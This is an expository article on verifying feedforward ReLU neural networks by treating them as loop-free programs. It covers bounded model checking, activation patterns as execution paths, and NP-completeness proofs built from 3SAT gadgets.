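# ReLU network verification as bounded model checking of loop-free programs

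## What do verifying a network and verifying a program ask?

Formal verification uses logic and mathematics to prove that a system behaves correctly on every input it may receive, including untested ones. Computer scientists have worked on proofs about programs since the late 1960s, and the aviation industry now relies on such proofs when it certifies flight software. Proofs about neural networks are newer. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) credits the first method to Pulina and Tacchella, who tried it on a network with a single hidden layer of three neurons.

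An algorithm can always decide whether a property holds for the most common kind of network, though it may take a very long time, whereas no algorithm can do this for programs in general. These are textbook results, but it is less clear whether the difference comes from networks and programs themselves or from which ones people compare.

### ReLU networks

A feedforward neural network is a stack of layers through which numbers pass once, from first to last. In the lecture notes of Bollig (2026), *Verification of Neural Networks*, a layer consists of a matrix of weights A, a vector of biases b and an activation function f, and it turns an input vector x into

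f(Ax + b).

Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, applies f, and passes the result to the next layer. In a ReLU network, f is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces all others with zero. Some layers, usually the last, may skip f and output the plain sum. Verification starts after training, so A and b are fixed.

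One of Bollig's examples is a network that computes the larger of its two inputs, x₁ and x₂. Its three hidden neurons compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(−x₂), and the output is the first two values added together, minus the third. On the input (3, 2), the hidden values are 1, 2 and 0, and the output is 3. On (2, 5), they are 0, 5 and 0, and the output is 5.

A ReLU is active when its input is positive and inactive otherwise. The activation pattern records which ReLUs are active on a given input. For (3, 2) the pattern is active, active, inactive, and for (2, 5) it is inactive, active, inactive. Once the pattern is known, the network reduces to sums and multiplications by constants.

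### The verification query

It isn't obvious what "correct" should mean for a network. As Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, points out, people train networks for tasks such as recognising cats precisely because they cannot define those tasks mathematically. What they can write down is a partial requirement, and it usually has two halves: a precondition P, which marks out the inputs of interest, and a postcondition Q, which marks out the acceptable outputs. If N is the function the network computes, the property is

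for every x, P(x) implies Q(N(x)).

The standard example is robustness, which means that a small change to an input should not change the network's answer. Albarghouthi uses an image of a handwritten 7, made of 784 pixels with brightness values between 0 and 1. The precondition admits every image in which each pixel lies within 0.1 of its original value. The postcondition is that the network still classifies the image as a 7. Testing cannot prove that this property holds, because the precondition admits infinitely many images.

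Verifiers therefore search for a counterexample, an x for which P(x) is true and Q(N(x)) is false, or establish that none exists (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025, *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*). A verification query is the question of whether some input in an allowed set leads to an output in a forbidden set. In the example, the allowed set is the cloud of images around the original 7, and the forbidden set contains every output in which some other digit scores at least as high as the 7. One can also pose nine separate queries, one for each other digit, each with a single linear inequality on the output.

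Here, "yes" means that a violation exists and "no" means that the property holds. This matters for the complexity results, because each is stated either for this question or for its complement, which asks whether the property holds.

### The same question about a program

Program verifiers usually get their properties as assertions, statements placed in the code that must be true whenever a run reaches them. A run that reaches an assertion and finds it false has hit an error. Clarke, Kroening and Lerda (2004), in *A Tool for Checking ANSI-C Programs*, give this fragment of C:

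```
x = x + y;
if (x != 1)
    x = 2;
else
    x++;
assert(x <= 3);
```

Verifying the program means checking whether any inputs, here the starting values of x and y, can make the assertion fail. An execution path is the sequence of branch outcomes on one run, and this program has two. If x + y differs from 1, the program sets x to 2. If x + y equals 1, the program adds 1 to the sum, so x is again 2. The assertion therefore holds for every input. If the last line asserted `x <= 1` instead, it would fail for every input.

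In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) describe network verification and software verification as similar tasks. Given a program and a safety property, a software verifier decides whether the property holds for all inputs and, if it doesn't, returns input values that lead to the failure. A C verifier's assumptions correspond to the precondition, since both restrict the inputs under consideration, and an assertion at the end of the code corresponds to the postcondition. Albarghouthi writes network properties in the notation that Tony Hoare introduced for programs in 1969, with the precondition in braces before the computation and the postcondition in braces after it.

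Theorists pose the network question in the same way. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) defines the problem as deciding whether some valid input leads to a valid output, where "valid" means only that it satisfies a given list of linear inequalities. The wording deliberately follows the notion of reachability in software verification. To look for errors, one specifies the forbidden outputs as the "valid" ones.

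### Decidable, undecidable, NP-complete

These are all decision problems, which are families of yes-or-no questions. A problem is decidable if a single algorithm always halts and answers every question in the family correctly, and undecidable if no such algorithm exists. Undecidability is a property of the whole family. Many individual programs, including the one above, are easy to verify, but no method can work for all programs.

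Program verification is undecidable in general by Rice's theorem of 1953, which covers every non-trivial property of what programs compute. The difficulty comes from loops and recursion, which can make it impossible to bound the length of a run in advance. According to Urban and Miné, a verification tool can therefore rely on human help, handle only a subset of programs, or sometimes raise false alarms or fail to finish.

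Among decidable problems there are still large differences in cost. NP is the class of problems whose yes-answers have short certificates that a computer can check quickly, where "short" and "quickly" mean that length and time grow no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. Take the Boolean satisfiability problem, SAT. Its instances are formulas built from true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not", such as

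(a or b) and (not a or c) and (not b or not c),

and the question is whether some choice of values makes the whole formula true. Here a = true, b = false, c = true does. Anyone can check that choice in a moment, and it serves as the certificate. Finding one is another matter, since a formula with n variables has 2ⁿ possible choices.

A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and every other problem in NP translates into it efficiently. SAT is NP-complete. A fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would yield a fast algorithm for all of them, but the known algorithms take exponential time on the worst instances. Every NP-complete problem is still decidable, because a computer can in principle try every certificate of the permitted length. Undecidable problems are different in kind, since no algorithm can solve every instance of one, however long it runs.

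When the verification query is whether some input violates the property, a "yes" answer has a certificate, and the obvious candidate is the offending input itself. Sälzer and Lange use the activation pattern instead. The opposite question, whether the property holds, is in co-NP, the class in which "no" answers have certificates. This is why Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, lists several properties of ReLU networks as co-NP-complete, while other authors, who consider whether a violation exists, call network verification NP-complete.

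### Solvers and bounded model checking

SAT solvers search for values that satisfy a logical formula, and they can handle many large formulas that arise in practice, despite hard worst cases. SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers extend them to formulas that also contain statements from a mathematical theory, such as arithmetic. The theory that matters most for ReLU networks is linear arithmetic, which allows addition, comparison and multiplication by constants, but not products of variables. For example, it includes the inequality 3x − 2y ≤ 5 but not xy ≤ 5.

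A ReLU fits into linear arithmetic with the help of a single "or". The equation y = ReLU(z) amounts to

(z ≤ 0 and y = 0) or (z > 0 and y = z).

Urban and Miné show how to build a whole query from such pieces. One set of constraints confines the inputs to the allowed set, another encodes the weighted sums of each layer, a third encodes the ReLUs, and the last requires the output to be a forbidden one. If the solver finds values that satisfy all the constraints, the input among them is a counterexample. If it proves that no such values exist, the property holds. Wurm observes that the formula grows only in proportion to the size of the network. The weighted sums are linear because the weights are constants. If the weights were also unknowns, each neuron would add products of two unknowns, and the formula would no longer be in linear arithmetic.

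The use of solvers to check programs grew out of hardware verification. In 1999, *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs*, by Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, introduced bounded model checking (BMC) for systems with finitely many states, such as digital circuits. The user picks a number k, and the method creates one copy of the system's variables for each moment from 0 to k. It then adds constraints that each moment follows from the one before and that the run violates the specification. A SAT solver can satisfy the resulting formula exactly when there is a counterexample of length k. The paper's opening example is a three-bit shift register that should be empty after three shifts but isn't, because it was deliberately designed to feed in a 1 instead of a 0 at each shift. Two steps are enough to expose the fault, since the formula has a solution in which every bit is 1 at every moment.

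Clarke and colleagues brought the idea to C code in 2004 with a tool named CBMC. Loops are what stands between a C program and a formula, and CBMC removes them by unrolling: it replaces each loop by a fixed number of copies of its body, each inside an `if` that carries the loop's condition. What remains is essentially assignments, branches and assertions. CBMC then gives a variable a new name at every assignment, so that the fragment above, which has no loop to unroll, becomes

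x₁ = x₀ + y₀, x₂ = 2, x₃ = x₁ + 1, and x₄ = x₂ if x₁ ≠ 1, otherwise x₃.

CBMC adds the negation of the assertion, x₄ > 3, to these equations, encodes the numbers as bits, and passes the result to a SAT solver. The solver finds no solution, so the assertion holds. The procedure for networks is very similar, since it also expresses the computation as constraints, adds the bad outcome and searches for a solution.

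### The usual contrast, and a challenge to it

The verification query for ReLU networks is NP-complete, whereas the corresponding question for programs is undecidable. Katz and colleagues announced the NP-completeness result in 2017, and Sälzer and Lange later repaired gaps in the proof and showed that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with just one layer. Manino and colleagues report both NP-completeness and undecidability, the first in their account of network verification and the second in a footnote, where they add that they made sure their own test programs were decidable. They draw no conclusion from the contrast, but a reader could easily infer that networks, though opaque, are more tractable than ordinary code.

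*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) argues that verifying any non-trivial property of a network must be undecidable, because a network is a program and software verification is undecidable. This contradicts the result that verifying linear properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. The argument fails because Rice's theorem is about the collection of all programs, and a problem that is undecidable for the whole collection can be decidable for many parts of it.

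That argument's premise, that a network is a program, is still worth keeping. Bollig says a network is not a program in the usual sense, because a machine writes or trains it, but adds that it follows a precise sequence of instructions. Albarghouthi says plainly that neural networks are programs. *On the algorithmic construction of deep ReLU networks* (2025) presents a single neuron as a conditional that outputs the weighted sum if it is at least zero and outputs zero otherwise. A feedforward network is a finite number of such steps, and the number of layers fixes in advance how long a run can be.

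On this view, a feedforward ReLU network may simply be a loop-free program, made up only of assignments and if-then-else branches, with no recursion. If so, the usual contrast is between one restricted kind of program and all programs, and it would be fairer to compare the network with other loop-free code. A fair comparison would also have to use the same arithmetic for both. The NP-completeness result assumes exact real numbers, whereas software verifiers, as Manino and colleagues stress, have to reason about the finite integers and rounded floating-point numbers that computers use.

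## How does a ReLU network turn into a loop-free program?

To see whether a feedforward ReLU network really is a loop-free program, one can write the program out. The network from Bollig's notes that computes the larger of two numbers is small enough to follow from start to finish:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂).

Suppose both inputs lie between 0 and 1 and the property is y ≤ 1. Anyone who knows that the network computes a maximum can see that the property holds. A verifier works from the weights alone, so it needs a longer proof.

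### Sums become assignments, ReLUs become branches

Schlüter and Nolte (2022), in *Introduction to Symbolic Execution of Neural Networks*, translate networks into programs with three rules. Each weighted sum becomes an assignment, each ReLU becomes an if-then-else that tests the sign of its input, and consecutive layers become consecutive blocks of code. Their target is WHILE, a small teaching language that takes its name from its loop statement, but the programs they generate never use that statement. In C-like notation, the rules turn the max network and its property into

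```
assume(x1 >= 0 && x1 <= 1);
assume(x2 >= 0 && x2 <= 1);
s = x1 - x2;
t = x2;
u = -x2;
if (s <= 0) s = 0;
if (t <= 0) t = 0;
if (u <= 0) u = 0;
y = s + t - u;
assert(y <= 1);
```

The assignments to s, t and u compute the weighted sums of the three hidden neurons. Each `if` implements a ReLU, and its "else" branch is empty because a ReLU leaves positive sums unchanged. On the input (0.8, 0.3), for instance, s is 0.5, t is 0.3 and u is −0.3. The last `if` sets u to 0, and y is 0.8.

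The `assume` lines hold the precondition and the `assert` line holds the postcondition. Sena, Song and colleagues (2021) use the same format in *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking*. In *The C Bounded Model Checker*, Kroening, Schrammel and Tautschnig (2023) warn that an assumption affects only the assertions after it, and that if no input satisfies the assumptions, the check passes without testing anything.

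In the lecture slides *Static Analysis for Machine Learning*, Urban (2024) writes a network with two hidden layers of two neurons in the same style, under the heading "Neural Networks as Programs". The program has one line for each sum and one for each ReLU, such as `x10 = 0 if x10 < 0 else x10`. Urban tests whether the sum is less than 0, while Schlüter and Nolte test whether it is at most 0. A sum of exactly 0 therefore takes different branches in the two versions, but the result is 0 in both.

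The translation adds an order of execution, which the network lacks. Albarghouthi describes a network as a data-flow graph, which records only the values that each operation needs. A program must also run the operations in some order. The hidden neurons of the max network don't depend on one another, so the program could also compute u before s. With exact arithmetic, the result would be the same. In floating-point arithmetic, the order of the additions inside a weighted sum can change the result. Manino and colleagues point out that the usual exchange formats for networks leave out such implementation details, which is one reason they verify C code instead.

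Schlüter and Nolte also explain why each neuron should have its own `if`. A layer of n neurons then needs only n `if` statements, whereas a single case distinction for the whole layer would need 2ⁿ branches, one for every combination of active and inactive neurons. Both versions have the same number of paths, so even the shorter code can have a very large number of them.

### The loops in real inference code

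Programmers don't write out large networks neuron by neuron. Inference code, which runs a trained network, usually stores the weights in arrays and works through them with for-loops. Gopinath, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks*, translate image classifiers into code of this kind for their tool DeepCheck. For each neuron, a loop multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by their weights and adds them up, and an if-then-else then applies the ReLU. For the hidden layer of the max network, such code might look like this:

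```
for (i = 0; i < 3; i++) {
    sum = bias[i];
    for (j = 0; j < 2; j++)
        sum = sum + weight[i][j] * x[j];
    if (sum > 0) h[i] = sum;
    else h[i] = 0;
}
```

The program usually has loops, but they can be fully unrolled because their bounds, the number of neurons in the layer and the number of inputs, are constants that don't depend on the input values. Unrolling both loops gives six copies of the inner assignment and three copies of the if-then-else. For the first neuron, the assignments add 1 · x₁ and −1 · x₂ to 0, which gives the sum s from the handwritten version.

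Unrolling also makes it clear that the arithmetic is linear. Inside the loop, `weight[i][j] * x[j]` looks like a product of two variables, which linear arithmetic doesn't include. In the unrolled code, `i` and `j` are known numbers, so a verifier can replace `weight[i][j]` with its constant value. *SMT-Based Bounded Model Checking for Embedded ANSI-C Software* (Cordeiro, Fischer and Marques-Silva, 2009) uses this simplification, called constant folding, for arrays whose contents are known in advance.

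According to Kroening and colleagues, CBMC can often determine automatically how many times a loop runs. For example, it can do this for a loop with the condition `i < 100`, even if the loop may stop early. Where it can't, the user supplies a limit, and CBMC can add an "unwinding assertion" after the last copy of the loop body to check that the loop would have ended there. If that check succeeds, the unrolled program covers every run of the original.

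According to *Software Verification with CPAchecker 3.0* (2024), a guide to another verifier, when the solver finds no violation, the verdict is "true" if all loops have finite bounds and the tool has unrolled them completely, and "unknown" otherwise. For programs with unbounded loops, bounded model checking is therefore mainly a way to find bugs. The code of a feedforward network always meets the condition for "true", so a search that finishes without finding a violation is a complete proof.

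Albarghouthi makes the same point about networks in a section titled "Where are the Loops?". A network's graph has no cycles. Even a recurrent network, which applies the same layer to each item in a sequence, can be unrolled to the length of the sequence. That length is known before the network runs, whereas the number of times a loop runs in an ordinary program may not be.

A loop with a constant bound can still unroll into an unmanageably large program. A three-line program whose loop runs a billion times unrolls into a billion copies of the loop body. Code for a fully connected layer, in which every neuron receives every output of the previous layer, avoids this problem because each pass through the inner loop uses its own weight. The unrolled program is therefore about as long as the table of weights that the original program already had to include. One of DeepCheck's networks has 784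 input pixels followed by four layers of ten neurons each, so its unrolled code contains 784 × 10 + 3 × 10 × 10 = 8,140 multiplications. Convolutional layers apply the same few weights to every patch of an image, so their unrolled code is longer than their weight tables, but it still grows only in proportion to the number of connections.

### From the code to one formula

A solver works with equations, and program assignments are not equations. The program for the max network first sets s to x₁ − x₂ and may later set it to 0. Read as equations, those two lines would force x₁ and x₂ to be equal. CBMC's renaming of variables, known as single static assignment form, removes the conflict. If s′, t′ and u′ stand for the values after the three `if` statements, the program and the negated property become

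```
0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1
0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1
s  = x₁ − x₂
t  = x₂
u  = −x₂
s′ = s if s > 0, otherwise 0
t′ = t if t > 0, otherwise 0
u′ = u if u > 0, otherwise 0
y  = s′ + t′ − u′
y  > 1
```

The verification query is whether any choice of numbers makes all ten lines true at once. The conditional lines merge the two branches of each `if`, so later lines can use s′ regardless of which branch produced it. SMT solvers accept such conditional expressions directly. Cordeiro, Fischer and Marques-Silva's tool translates C programs this way and lets users represent program variables as either real numbers or fixed-length bit strings. With real numbers, the formula above is in linear arithmetic.

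No choice of numbers satisfies it. Since x₂ is at least 0, u is at most 0, so u′ is 0 and t′ is x₂. This leaves y = s′ + x₂, and only the first ReLU still has two cases to check. If s is positive, then s′ is x₁ − x₂ and y is x₁. Otherwise, s′ is 0 and y is x₂. Both inputs are at most 1, so y is too, which contradicts the last line. The property therefore holds for all of the infinitely many allowed inputs.

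If the property were y ≤ 0.9 instead, the last line would be y > 0.9 and the formula would have solutions. One is x₁ = 0.95 and x₂ = 0.3, which gives s′ = 0.65, t′ = 0.3, u′ = 0 and y = 0.95. A bounded model checker would translate such a solution back into a list of assignments, so the user can follow the failing run line by line.

Bollig gets practically the same formula without writing any code, by translating the network layer by layer, and sets this same max network as an exercise. The two methods agree because, once a bounded model checker has unrolled the loops in a network's code, it only has to name the intermediate values.

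Those names also keep the formula small. Without them, each neuron's expression would have to include the full expression of every neuron that feeds into it. A network with ten inputs and ten layers of ten neurons each has 1,000 weights. With a name for every intermediate value, its formula has about 1,000 products of a weight and a variable, plus one two-way choice for each of the 100 ReLUs. After full substitution, the inputs would appear ten billion times in the expression for a single output, because each layer multiplies the number of appearances by ten. With names, a new neuron adds only its own sum and its own choice, so the formula grows linearly with the unrolled program.

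### Activation patterns are execution paths

Each `if` in the translated program has two outcomes, which correspond to an active and an inactive neuron. A run of the program follows one path, and the list of branch outcomes along it is the network's activation pattern on that input. Gopinath and colleagues base their tool on this correspondence. They note that the branches appear only when one writes the ReLU as an if-then-else, and that a network as usually drawn has none.

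With n ReLUs there are up to 2ⁿ paths. The max network has three ReLUs and therefore eight conceivable paths, but inputs between 0 and 1 can follow only four of them:

| ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | ReLU(x₂) | ReLU(−x₂) | Allowed inputs that take this path | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | inactive | x₁ > x₂ > 0 | y = x₁ |
| inactive | active | inactive | x₂ ≥ x₁ and x₂ > 0 | y = x₂ |
| active | inactive | inactive | x₂ = 0 and x₁ > 0 | y = x₁ |
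| inactive | inactive | inactive | x₁ = x₂ = 0 | y = 0 |
| either | inactive | active | none: x₂ would have to be negative | |
| either | active | active | none: x₂ and −x₂ cannot both be positive | |

Almost all inputs take one of the first two paths in the table, where the output is x₁ or x₂. The next two paths cover only the edge of the input square where x₂ = 0. The last two rows stand for two paths each. Some inputs can take the paths where the third ReLU is active and the second is inactive, but the precondition excludes those inputs. The paths where both are active are infeasible for any input. *Neural Network Verification with DSE*, by Böing, Howar and colleagues, explains infeasible paths with the same pattern, in which two ReLUs receive the same input with opposite weights, so at most one of them can be active.

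Many of the conceivable paths in larger networks may also be infeasible. The worked example of Schlüter and Nolte has two inputs and seven ReLUs, which allow for 128 patterns, but the tree of paths has only 13 leaves after they remove the infeasible ones. They still cite theoretical and practical results that indicate exponential growth in the number of feasible paths, and they consider a complete list out of reach for most networks of interest, which have at least 100 neurons.

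### Listing the paths or solving one formula

One of the two ways to use the translated program is symbolic execution, which runs the program on symbols such as x₁ and x₂ instead of numbers. At each `if`, it follows both branches and records the condition for each. Each path ends with a list of conditions on the inputs and an expression for the output, and a solver can check whether any input satisfies the conditions and violates the property.

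ReLU networks are unusually good material for this method. In an ordinary program, the expressions can grow more and more complicated along a path. In a network, every assignment on a fixed path is affine, meaning that it consists of a weighted sum plus a constant, and a chain of affine steps is again affine. If one layer computes A₁x + b₁ and the next computes A₂ times that result plus b₂, then together they compute

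A₂(A₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (A₂A₁)x + (A₂b₁ + b₂).

A symbolic executor can therefore store the computation so far on a path as one matrix and one vector, however deep the network is. *Towards Rigorous Understanding of Neural Networks via Semantics-preserving Transformations* (2023) adds that symbolic execution can in principle be exact, because the computation is finite and has no cycles. On the path at the top of the table, the executor would record the conditions x₁ − x₂ > 0, x₂ > 0 and −x₂ ≤ 0 and the output x₁. To check the property, the solver then looks for an x₁ between 0 and 1 that is greater than 1.

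Checking a single path takes little enough computation to be useful by itself. DeepCheck fixes the path that the network follows on an image and lets one pixel vary. A solver then looks for a value of that pixel that changes the label while the network stays on the same path. In one image of a handwritten 3, the tool found that only one pixel changes the label to 8 when made black. This search can find violations but can't rule them out, because another value of the pixel might switch a ReLU and cause a violation on a different path.

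A proof has to cover every feasible path. Böing and colleagues used dynamic symbolic execution to try to list all feasible paths of a translated network. Their smaller network has 19 ReLUs and so 2¹⁹ = 524,288 conceivable paths. Generating all of these before testing them was infeasible. Testing partial paths after each layer worked much better, because once the conditions on a partial path contradict one another, every continuation of it can be dropped. Specialised network verifiers also discard whole groups of paths early, using bounds on each neuron's input.

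Bounded model checking, the other way to use the program, doesn't list paths. The formula for a network with 19 ReLUs contains 19 two-way choices instead of listing half a million cases. The solver must still find a combination of choices that satisfies the formula or prove that none does, which takes exponential time in the worst case. Often it can rule out many cases with one deduction. In the max example, the fact that x₂ is at least 0 fixed both t′ and u′ and left two of the eight cases.

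Böing and colleagues compared the two approaches on a second network, with 38 ReLUs and a simple assertion about its outputs. They first gave solvers the whole problem as one formula. MathSAT, which is optimised for linear arithmetic, took 43 minutes, while the widely used Z3 took more than five days. Listing the feasible paths took 15 hours, and checking the property on them took another 5 minutes and 25 seconds. The list of paths doesn't depend on the property, so it can be reused to check others. If each property took as long to check as this one, listing the paths would take less total time than MathSAT after about 24 properties.

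The path search, which used Z3, was about eight times faster than giving Z3 the whole formula, but MathSAT solved the same formula about 20 times faster than the path search. The choice of solver therefore mattered at least as much as the choice of method. This comparison covers only one network and one property, and Böing and colleagues call their implementation very unoptimised.

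## Why is checking a ReLU network as hard as checking a loop-free program?

The verification query is NP-complete both for ReLU networks and for loop-free programs in linear arithmetic. Every known method of checking a translated network therefore takes exponential time in the worst case.

Proving that the problem is in NP requires a certificate that can be checked in polynomial time, and proving that it is NP-hard requires a polynomial-time translation from a known NP-complete problem.

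### The activation pattern as a certificate

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a verifier for networks about ten times larger than earlier tools could handle, and claimed in an appendix that the verification query is NP-complete. The certificate is an input that violates the property being checked, which can be checked quickly by running the network on it. But a certificate must also be short, and the inputs are real numbers, which can have any number of digits. Sälzer and Lange pointed out that the proof gives no limit on the length of the input, so it doesn't rule out a network whose only violating inputs are too long to serve as certificates.

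Sälzer and Lange's own certificate, the activation pattern, has one bit for each ReLU. Given the pattern, a computer can keep just one of the two linear cases for each ReLU. Take the max network again, with the property y ≤ 0.9 and the pattern active, active, inactive. The query becomes

```
0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1
0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1
x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0     s′ = x₁ − x₂
x₂ ≥ 0          t′ = x₂
−x₂ ≤ 0         u′ = 0
y = s′ + t′ − u′
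y > 0.9
```

These constraints no longer contain an "or", so they form a linear program, a list of linear equations and inequalities that must all hold at once. Algorithms can solve linear programs in polynomial time. The earlier counterexample, x₁ = 0.95 and x₂ = 0.3, is one solution. If a certificate gives a wrong pattern, the linear program has no solution and the checker rejects the certificate. This happens, for example, when all three ReLUs are inactive, because the constraints then force y to be 0. A violation exists exactly when at least one pattern leads to a solvable linear program.

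Linear programming allows ≤ and ≥ but not strict inequalities, so the last line needs an adjustment. One can replace y > 0.9 with y ≥ 0.9 + t and maximize t subject to t ≤ 1. The original constraints have a solution exactly when the maximum is positive.

If a network has a violating input, it has one short enough to serve as a certificate. Sälzer and Lange (2022) prove this in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* using the standard theorem that if a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one whose length is polynomial in the size of the linear program.

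### The same certificate for programs

The same argument applies to any loop-free program in linear arithmetic. A run reaches each `if` at most once, so a list with one outcome per `if` determines the execution path and serves as the certificate. To check the list, a computer keeps the assignments on that path, gives variables new names as CBMC does, and adds the condition for each branch and the negated assertion. The result is again a linear program. For a translated network, the certificate is the activation pattern.

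The numbers also stay short in binary. A program that doubles x a thousand times multiplies it by 2¹⁰⁰⁰, which has only 1,001 binary digits.

Branches in programs need a little more care than ReLUs. When a ReLU's input is exactly 0, both cases give 0, so both can include the boundary. The two branches of

```
if (x > 0) y = 1;
else y = 0;
```

disagree at x = 0, so the first one needs the strict condition x > 0. The extra variable t takes care of this as before. Sälzer and Lange also cover such jumps, since their later proof allows any activation function made up of finitely many straight pieces. A condition such as `x != 1` can hold in two ways, x < 1 or x > 1, and the certificate has to record which. If some variables must be integers, the remaining problem is a mixed-integer linear program, for which nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm. That problem is itself in NP, however, so it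 is enough to add the integer values to the certificate.

### Turning a formula into a network

For hardness, the usual starting point is 3SAT, a restricted form of SAT that is still NP-complete. A 3SAT formula consists of clauses joined by "and". Each clause joins three literals by "or", and a literal is a variable or its negation. An example with two clauses is

(a or not b or c) and (not a or b or not c).

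The network gets one input for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Small groups of neurons, known as gadgets, imitate the logical operations. Manino and colleagues use these:

| Meaning | Gadget |
|---|---|
| not x | 1 − x |
| x₁ or … or xₙ | 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − … − xₙ) |
| x₁ and … and xₙ | ReLU(x₁ + … + xₙ − (n − 1)) |
| x is 0 or 1 | x − ReLU(2x − 1) = 0 |

In the "or" gadget, a single true input brings the ReLU to 0 and the result to 1, and further true inputs change nothing. In the "and" gadget, the sum exceeds n − 1 only if all n inputs are 1. The last gadget is needed because a network accepts every number between 0 and 1. The expression x − ReLU(2x − 1) equals x up to 1/2 and 1 − x after that, so on this interval it is zero only at 0 and 1.

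In the example, one neuron per clause detects failure. The first clause is false when a is 0, b is 1 and c is 0, and its neuron computes

f₁ = ReLU(1 − a − (1 − b) − c) = ReLU(b − a − c).

For the second clause, the same steps give f₂ = ReLU(a + c − b − 1). Each of f₁ and f₂ is 1 if its clause is false and 0 if it is true. The network has two outputs. The first, y₁ = 1 − f₁ − f₂, is 1 only if no clause is false. The second, y₂, is the sum of the three tents for a, b and c, and is 0 only if every input is 0 or 1. The allowed inputs are all those between 0 and 1, and the forbidden set is y₁ = 1 and y₂ = 0.

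| a, b, c | f₁ | f₂ | y₁ | y₂ | Forbidden output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3/2 | no |

The assignment in the first row satisfies the formula, and the network reaches the forbidden set. In the second row, all three literals of the second clause are false, so f₂ is 1 and y₁ drops to 0. The third row shows why y₂ is necessary. If every input is 1/2, every literal is also 1/2, and the literals of any clause add up to 3/2, which is enough for the "or" gadget to count the clause as true. This happens for every 3SAT formula, even an unsatisfiable one, so without y₂ the answer to the query would always be "yes".

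With y₂, the network can produce a forbidden output exactly when the formula is satisfiable. For v variables and m clauses, the network has only m + 2v hidden neurons. A fast method for verification queries would therefore solve 3SAT quickly, and with it every other problem in NP. Manino and colleagues use the construction to generate 96 test programs whose correct verdicts they know in advance.

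The proof also applies to loop-free programs, because the network translates into one of about the same size. A program could omit the last gadget, since `if (a >= 0.5) a = 1; else a = 0;` rounds the input to 0 or 1.

### The faulty gadget and its repair

The "0 or 1" gadget is where the original hardness proof went wrong. Katz and colleagues chose a very small number ε and required

ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε)

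to lie between 0 and ε. They meant this to admit only inputs within ε of 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange noticed that it admits every x between 0 and 1. At x = 1/2, for instance, both ReLUs are 0, and so is their sum. Since setting every input to 1/2 also satisfies every clause gadget, the original construction gives the answer "yes" for all 3SAT formulas.

Sälzer and Lange's replacement is

ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2,

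which is the distance from x to 1/2, minus 1/2. It is zero only at 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues repaired the gadget in a slightly different way in an extended version of their article, but according to Sälzer and Lange, that version still has no bound on the length of the input. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, accordingly write that Katz and colleagues claimed the theorem and that Sälzer and Lange showed it. Their own summary of the proof prints another faulty version of the gadget, which gives 1/2 instead of 0 at x = 0. This doesn't affect the theorem, because they refer to the earlier article for the details.

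Nobody seems to have doubted the theorem itself. Sälzer and Lange said from the start that they saw no reason to.

### How simple a hard network can be

One might expect the difficulty to come from depth, but a single hidden layer and a single output are enough. Sälzer and Lange merge the two outputs into one. For the example formula, their network computes

y = |a − 1/2| + |b − 1/2| + |c − 1/2| − f₁ − f₂,

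where each absolute value is the sum of two ReLUs, and the query asks whether y can equal 3/2. Each absolute value is at most 1/2 and reaches 1/2 only if its input is 0 or 1. The failure neurons can only lower the total. So y is 3/2 exactly when all three inputs are 0 or 1 and both clauses are true. This network has eight ReLUs, and in general the number is 2v + m.

Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem stays NP-hard even if every weight and bias is zero, one fixed positive number or one fixed negative number, though those networks have more layers.

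The gadgets still depend on weights that fit together exactly, but Soltanalian (2026) proves in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* that a little random noise does not remove the hard cases. The construction has one hidden layer with four ReLUs for each clause. If k ≥ 1 literals of a clause are true, three of these ReLUs together contribute k/3 to the output and the fourth subtracts (k − 1)/3, so the clause adds exactly 1/3. A false clause adds nothing. Inputs strictly between 0 and 1 never give a higher output than the best choice of 0s and 1s, so the maximum output is one third of the largest number of clauses that can be true together.

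Johan Håstad proved that it is NP-hard to tell satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment fails at least a tenth of the clauses. With m clauses, the network's highest outputs in these two cases differ by at least m/30, which is enough to tolerate some noise. Soltanalian adds independent random noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005, to every weight and bias. The probability that this noise changes the answer is at most e^(−m/8). An exact verifier whose average running time was polynomial on all such noisy networks would therefore give fast randomised algorithms for every problem in NP, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely. Soltanalian's theorem concerns networks designed to be hard before the noise is added, so it doesn't imply that trained networks are usually hard.

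### How a program's run becomes a formula

All of this relies on SAT being NP-complete, which Stephen Cook proved in 1971 and Leonid Levin proved independently. The proof works by unrolling a computation.

For any problem in NP, there is a Turing machine that reads a question and a certificate and accepts or rejects within T steps, where T is polynomial in the length of the question. The machine has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules. In T steps the head can visit at most about T cells. The formula in the proof has Boolean variables for each of these cells at every step, which record the symbol in the cell, whether the head is there and, if so, the machine's internal state. Its clauses fix the question on the tape at the start but leave the certificate open, require each step to follow from the previous one by the rules,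 and require the machine to accept.

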